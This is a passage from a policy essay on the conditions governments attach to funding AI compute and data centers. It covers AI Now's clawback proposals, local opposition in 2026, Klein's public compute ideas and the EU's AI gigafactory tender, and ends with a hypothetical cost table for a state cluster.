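The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks the CHIPS conditions were too weak. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* argues that many of them were not legally binding and that officials rolled them back. The institute wants Congress to write the next conditions into law and require agencies to enforce them.

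AI Now's main tool is the clawback, a rule that makes a company return public money if it breaks a promise. Clawbacks would be automatic and proportional to the breach. Officials would check job claims against wage records and energy claims against audited utility bills rather than take the company's word. A company that repeatedly broke its promises would lose its support and have to repay it with interest. AI Now modeled its clawbacks on the CHIPS Act, under which a company that does forbidden research with certain foreign entities can lose its entire award.

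The conditions go well beyond anything that Commerce asked of chipmakers. Developers would:

- pay all the costs of serving their data centers, so that other customers' bills don't rise;
- use renewable power at every hour, with no oil, gas or nuclear energy and no diesel backup;
- accept local and state approval processes, and give up state and local tax breaks;
- stay neutral in union drives, hire locally and report water and energy use every month;
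- keep executive pay under $5 million until Congress or regulators have put strong protections in place.

AI Now also thinks localities should demand child care for all workers.

The AI Now Institute would prefer a ban on data centers on federal land. Failing that, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for public research institutions to own and run them, which would exclude a tenant like OpenAI.

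The chip program's record supports part of this diagnosis, since the statutory wage rule survived the change of administration better than the child care rule did. Supporters who want a condition to outlast an election should try to put it into law. But officials also could not waive the wage rule when it led to large bills for back pay. A binding version of AI Now's list would contain many rules that officials could not waive. The ban on diesel, for instance, would apply even at a site where batteries could not yet cover a long power failure.

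AI Now and Klein also disagree about what counts as failure. Klein wanted the fabs and feared that conditions would stop them. AI Now wants to repeal federal tax incentives for data centers and says its conditions should not become an excuse for new subsidies. If strict terms lead a company to build less, AI Now would not necessarily consider that a failure. Someone who thinks the country urgently needs more computing power will judge the same result differently, and better evidence about delays wouldn't settle the disagreement.

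To keep companies from going elsewhere, the institute would attach its conditions to existing tax breaks as well as to land and grants. These tax breaks include a 2025 provision that lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment immediately. Few developers would want to give that up, so conditions attached to it would reach private sites too. They would also do far more harm if Congress got them wrong.

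### Do conditions cost time or buy consent?

Defenders of conditions often argue that a project will face less resistance if it gives its neighbors something, so spending time on terms at the start saves time later.

In November 2018 Amazon announced a new headquarters in Queens with 25,000 jobs. The city and state offered nearly $3 billion in incentives. Officials had negotiated in secret and planned to use a state process that avoided a City Council vote. Local politicians and some unions objected to the subsidy, the likely effect on rents and Amazon's opposition to unions. The company withdrew three months later, even though most New Yorkers had supported the deal in polls.

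In 2022 New York passed the Green CHIPS law, which offered up to $10 billion in tax credits to chip manufacturers. To qualify, a company had to pay prevailing wages for construction, plan to limit its emissions, and invest in workers and the community. Micron then chose Clay, near Syracuse, for its fabs. It could receive $5.5 billion from the state for about 9,000 jobs, and it pledged $250 million toward a $500 million community fund. The deal survived even though the state was offering roughly $600,000 per job, about five times what it had offered Amazon.

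That is compatible with the idea that conditions win consent, but the two cases differed in many other ways. Queens had expensive housing and plenty of employers, whereas the Syracuse area had been losing factories for decades and the county had spent years preparing an industrial site. Both parties supported chipmaking as a matter of national security. Construction unions had backed Amazon too, so wage guarantees can't explain the whole difference. Micron also faced legal challenges despite the conditions.

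Data centers have less to offer a town than either project did. The Energy Department expects a $100 billion investment at Paducah to create about 600 permanent jobs (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). Local governments therefore tend to ask for cash.

The draft terms that Pike County (2026) published in November for the Portsmouth campus show how such a bargain can work. Each of up to 17 buildings would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion to schools, the county and other local bodies if it built all 17. It would owe $120 million of that by September 2029 whether or not any building was operating. The county proposed another $300 million for other communities, linked to a sales tax exemption on construction materials. The company had not yet agreed to the terms, and the county was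 asking residents for comment.

A county can easily enforce this condition, since it only has to check whether the money arrived. But the condition doesn't address electricity bills, water or air pollution, which are among the main reasons people oppose data centers. Building on federal land cannot avoid these disputes entirely. The administration has been using federal land partly to overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), but Kentucky's utility regulators must still approve the power agreement at Paducah, and Ohio's siting board has scheduled hearings on a gas plant at Portsmouth.

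### Opposition in 2026

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Polls quoted by The New Republic early in the year were mixed. In one, by Politico and Public First, 37 percent of respondents supported data centers and 28 percent opposed them. By August, a University of Pennsylvania survey reported by Cook found that about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their own area, up 12 percent in about four months. People under 30 were the most opposed. The rise within the Pennsylvania survey is better evidence of the change than the difference between the two polls, because they asked different questions and people often accept in general what they don't want nearby.

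Local governments have responded with bans and pauses. Prince George's County in Maryland, St. Charles in Missouri and several counties in Georgia and Indiana had stopped new data center construction by early 2026. Both counties around Oak Ridge later adopted two-year moratoriums, but these don't apply inside the city.

New York went further on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul, who had signed the Green CHIPS law, paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to one year. In a press release carried in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, she promised rules to protect the environment and electricity customers, and a "Community Investment Framework" to help localities get money from developers. She also wanted to repeal the sales tax exemption for massive data centers. The legislature had already passed its own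 one-year moratorium, but Hochul acted by executive order instead, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. The pause halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

New York's one-year halt is longer than any delay anyone has traced to the CHIPS child care rule. Supporters of conditions can fairly say that the state stopped everything because it had no adequate rules in place. Critics can answer that it is now writing a new set of conditions while $10 billion of projects wait. Who is right depends on whether opposition falls once the rules exist, which New York won't know until it lifts the pause.

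Neighbors seem most likely to accept a data center if the conditions address their complaints, for example by requiring the developer to pay for its own power lines and limit its water use. It is much less clear why requiring a share of American-made chips, or computing time for startups, would win over someone worried about an electricity bill. Those conditions need to be worth their cost for other reasons.

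### Side goals from the right

Republicans attach side goals to federal money too. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. It created a task force to challenge the laws in court and directed the Commerce Department, as far as the law allowed, to deny states with such laws the federal broadband money left over after paying for the networks. Other agencies had to examine whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants.

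Congress had declined to do this itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Supporters argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow down a national industry, which may be a good reason for a federal AI law. But Congress created the broadband program to connect homes to the internet, and a state's AI rules don't affect how quickly a contractor can lay cable. By Klein's standard, this is a plainer case of a side goal than most of the CHIPS conditions, where the department could at least argue that child care would help companies find construction workers.

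## Public compute and publicly controlled AI

Klein has since proposed AI projects for the government itself. His New York Times column of May 31, 2026, *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*, also ran in the San Juan Daily Star as *There's something else we should be worrying about*. He argued that the policy debate had concentrated on preventing AI's harms and neglected its possible public benefits. He made four main proposals:

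- a public option, perhaps including "at least one frontier-level model under direct public control";
- public compute, meaning computing power for AI that a government owns or pays for, at prices universities and public agencies can afford;
- guaranteed markets, in which the government names a result it wants, such as a drug, and promises to buy it;
- new public datasets like the Protein Data Bank, which the National Science Foundation began funding in the 1970s and which made DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold possible.

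He called this a bare sketch and gave no budget.

### Klein's agenda and his own objection

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied a week later in *The government has no business in AI* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner. He cited the CHIPS Act as proof that governments "pile on" counterproductive requirements. He wrote that a future administration might insist on union staff or American-made equipment, that legislators would fight over where to put the data center, and that the model would be obsolete before it was finished. He makes much the same complaint as Klein did in his 2023 column, but doesn't mention it.

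Klein has a good answer for most of his list. He proposed several separate projects, each with one main aim, as he had wanted to do with child care and chips. Buying time on existing machines requires no construction, and a guaranteed market costs the government little unless somebody produces the result.

But Klein would guarantee a market only if the result is also "distributed equitably", and that condition could become a side goal. His model is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program for COVID-19 vaccines, in which the government bought the doses and people got them free. The condition puts almost no burden on drug developers if the government handles distribution again, but the program starts to resemble the CHIPS funding notice if developers must write equity plans to qualify.

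The public frontier model is harder to defend. Like a fab, it faces something close to Ozimek's pass/fail test, because a model that falls well behind its private rivals is no longer at the frontier. It would also attract demands about which sources to trust and which values to build in, as Nighohossian points out. A less ambitious version avoids some of these problems. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) proposes public models as a baseline that private companies must match or beat to win business, and mentions Apertus, a Swiss public model, as a forerunner. A baseline can be useful without being the best model available. The article also proposes keeping two goals separate, with taxes used to share AI's profits and public models used to influence how AI develops.

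### Two American programs

The National AI Research Resource is the closest federal program to Klein's second proposal. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The task force set four goals: more innovation, more diverse talent, greater research capacity and trustworthy AI. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 on a much smaller budget, relying heavily on computing time and other help from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a center to run a permanent version.

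The program's four goals overlap. Its purpose is to give computing time to researchers outside the richest institutions, which also serves the goal of more diverse talent. The pilot was small more because of limited funding than because of conditions.

California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law, SB 53, created a 14-member group to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The cluster is meant to support AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. Three of the members represent labor organizations, and another three come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Klein might well see this as an early example of everything-bagel liberalism. However, the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the group's first task is to write a report, due by January 1, 2027. Considering many aims does little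 harm at the planning stage, as long as somebody later chooses among them.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European program is much larger. In July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories". An earlier plan had envisaged about €20 billion for four or five sites with some 100,000 advanced chips each. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) replaced it with two sizes, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

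| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. The advertised total is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The expansion money depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Companies pay to build and run the sites, and governments buy computing time for five years after each one opens. Fully expanded, the seven sites would need a total of at least 600,000 H100 equivalents. Meta alone planned to have nearly that many by the end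 of 2024, according to Kyosovska and Renda's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025).

The gigafactories have two official purposes, competitiveness and sovereignty, and the sovereignty goal comes with many conditions. A bidder must build in an EU country, appoint a coordinator under European control, and have a letter from the host government promising money. Staff inside the EU must run the critical systems. Bidders must also screen users, let a public body oversee ownership changes, and plan for European-controlled software within four years of opening. They are encouraged, but not required, to use European-designed chips.

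Bidders may find it hard to tell how strict some of these conditions are. EuroHPC JU lists them as minimum requirements and warns that it will reject bids that miss any, but it also marks most of them to be scored. The CHIPS office avoided this kind of points system. In the first stage, technical quality and financial feasibility count for 40 percent each and potential impact for 20 percent, and EuroHPC JU eliminates any bid that scores below 60 out of 100. The second stage adds scale and price. A weak sovereignty plan could therefore cause a bidder to lose a close contest.

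Officials relaxed the sovereignty goal where it might have kept sites from opening. Large customers, including American cloud companies, can run their share of a gigafactory outside most of the sovereignty rules, although user screening still applies. In March, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium in which a non-European cloud giant was dominant. The requirement for a European-controlled coordinator partly meets that request. The chips will still come largely from abroad, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

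### Research hubs and cheap power

Klein's argument may apply best to location, because a program that tries to include many countries can end up building in poorly suited places. Kyosovska and Renda, of the Brussels think tank CEPS, examined the locations of the 13 smaller "AI factories" announced before October 2025. They scored European regions from 0 to 100 on each of AI publications, patents and venture capital for AI startups since 2021, then added the three scores. Only three of the factories, near Paris, in Stuttgart and in Jülich, were in the top 20 regions. Nine of the 13 were going to sites that already had EuroHPC supercomputers.

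The researchers scored energy by combining national electricity prices, the share of renewable power and carbon intensity. Norway, Sweden and Finland scored highest. In a separate comparison of estimated prices, only the Swedish factory and, to some extent, the Finnish one were comparable with AI centers in the United States and China.

Distance from research hubs matters less than expensive electricity. Researchers can use a computer remotely, and Kyosovska and Renda acknowledge that the United States also builds many data centers far from Silicon Valley. But the operator has to pay for electricity for as long as the computer runs. The study can't show that political balance caused the mismatch, and reusing supercomputer sites may have saved time.

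Kyosovska and Renda recommend concentrating the gigafactories in fewer, energy-efficient zones. EuroHPC JU instead expects them to be in at least seven countries, according to its launch announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The funding rules probably explain much of this spread. A government has less reason to pay hundreds of millions of euros for a machine in a neighboring country, so national funding may depend on spreading the sites out.

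### Too many conditions or too few customers?

The deadline for bids, originally November 12, has already slipped. EuroHPC JU later set it at December 3 for large sites and, in a notice of November 5, moved it to February 4, 2027 for medium sites. It explained that some countries needed more time to complete their budget procedures. This delay came from the matching-money rule, and it fits the CHIPS officials' warning about requirements that another body controls, because EuroHPC JU can relax its own view of a software plan but can't pass a national budget.

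Any future trouble could instead come from too few customers wanting the computing time. Klein wrote that demand for compute already exceeds supply. That may be true worldwide, but a particular site in Europe could still lack customers at the price it has to charge. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reported that an earlier invitation drew 77 proposals, but those came from would-be builders. They show that companies want to sell subsidized computing, but are weaker evidence that customers will buy it.

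The finances make this a real danger. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. A medium site would initially receive about €200 million in public purchases, half from the EU and half from national governments. Even if the expansion money arrives, private customers will have to cover most of the cost.

The two explanations are also connected, because the sovereignty rules may create demand. EuroHPC JU argues that companies and public agencies with sensitive data will use a gigafactory only if foreign governments can't access that data. A startup that mainly wants cheap computing may prefer a site without the extra cost. Customers willing to pay more for European control would be good evidence for the rules, while idle chips at a well-run site would suggest weak demand. This evidence won't be available for a while, since Euronews' *EU opens call for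 seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for operation. For now, finding customers looks like a bigger risk than meeting the conditions.

### Why some advocates want more goals

The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies AI's effects on society, think public compute can do harm if governments attach no conditions. Much of the money goes to the companies that already dominate chips and cloud computing. Researchers learn to use those companies' tools, so a program meant to widen access can entrench the companies' position. New data centers also use more electricity and water. On this view, a government that asks only for more computing is not neutral, because it accepts the existing market as the way to provide it.

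Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, makes a related argument about private companies, calling control over compute a "tool of domination". If that is right, it matters a great deal who owns and supplies a public cluster. Kyosovska and Renda, whose study criticizes Europe's choice of sites, likewise recommend several additional goals for the EU: buying from more chip suppliers, requiring or favoring open-source designs, and pairing the factories with research on trustworthy AI.

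These goals can conflict with access. If a less established chip supplier provides less computing for the same money, fewer researchers can use it. Officials then have to decide how much access to give up for a more competitive market, and calling both goals "public interest" doesn't help them choose.

The EU's approach to software is a sensible compromise. A gigafactory can open with whatever software works and introduce European software later. But the first public contract pays for only five years of service, and the European software isn't due until the fourth year. By then governments will have made most of their first-phase payments, so they will have little leverage over an operator that misses the deadline unless expansion money is still to come.

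### Are security and safety side goals?

Securing the site and the data is usually part of a program's purpose when the program can't work without it. A hospital can't train a model on patient records if outsiders can read them, and a government that pays for a frontier model gets much less for its money if a rival steals the model.

The word "sovereignty" can cover much more than that, however. Europe's sovereignty rules include safeguards against unauthorized access, which protect users directly, and a plan to develop European software. The plan may reduce dependence on American companies in the long run, but it is also industrial policy for European software firms. Supporters should have to defend it as industrial policy, including its cost, even if it appears under the same heading as data protection.

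The need for safety testing depends more on what people use the computers for. Testing whether a public frontier model could help someone make a weapon is part of deciding whether to release it. A biologist who trains a small model to count cells doesn't need that test, and requiring it would waste staff time. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would catch most of the relevant cases without delaying everyone else.

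Safety requirements can also be justified regardless of a program's purpose. Fire exits in a school, for example, are not a side goal of the school but a limit on how anyone may run a building. If a safety rule protects outsiders in this way, it should normally apply to private AI developers too, and it fits best in a general law. The EU partly follows this approach. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* says that AI developed at the sites will follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics, and the bidding rules require compliance with the EU's AI Act, which applies far beyond the gigafactories. California's SB 53 likewise puts safety duties on large private developers separately from its plans for CalCompute.

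Where general laws are weak, a government may reasonably refuse to pay for something it would not yet forbid. As with any other funding condition, it must then say what the rule prevents and who will check compliance.

### An illustration: one cluster, five conditions

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a state spends $500 million on a computing cluster for university researchers and public agencies. The equipment will be useful for about five years, so a year of computing is worth roughly $100 million. Legislators propose five conditions.

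| Condition | Does it serve the stated purpose? | Who can waive it? | Cost in time or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Yes, especially for agencies with private data | The operator, for projects with no sensitive data | $25 million |
| Safety testing | Yes for powerful models, hardly at all for small ones | The operator, below a set size | $2 million a year; two weeks for each large project |
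| Building in a poorer region | Not directly, since researchers work remotely | Only the legislature | Nine months for a new power line |
| Clean power at every hour | No, though it limits harm to others | The state's environmental regulator | Twelve months to install batteries |
| A fifth of the time for small firms | No; it takes time from the intended users | The operator, if firms leave hours unused | Up to $20 million of computing a year |

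The security requirement should stay, and so should safety testing, with a size threshold. The reserved time is expensive, but the operator can reduce the loss by charging firms or returning unused hours to researchers. If the legislature had created the cluster to help startups, reserving time would serve that purpose directly, and a fifth might be too little.

The regional rule and the clean power rule need more thought, though the state might still want both, for jobs and for the climate. It could prefer a poorer region only among sites that already have enough power, and it could let the cluster open on ordinary grid electricity but set a firm date for adding the batteries. Otherwise, if the chips arrive a year before the power does, the state loses about $100 million of computing. It could avoid that loss by ordering the chips later, but the researchers would still have to wait.

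The total delay also depends on the order of the work. The two conditions together add 12 months if builders can put up the power line and install the batteries at the same time, and 21 months if they have to finish the line first.
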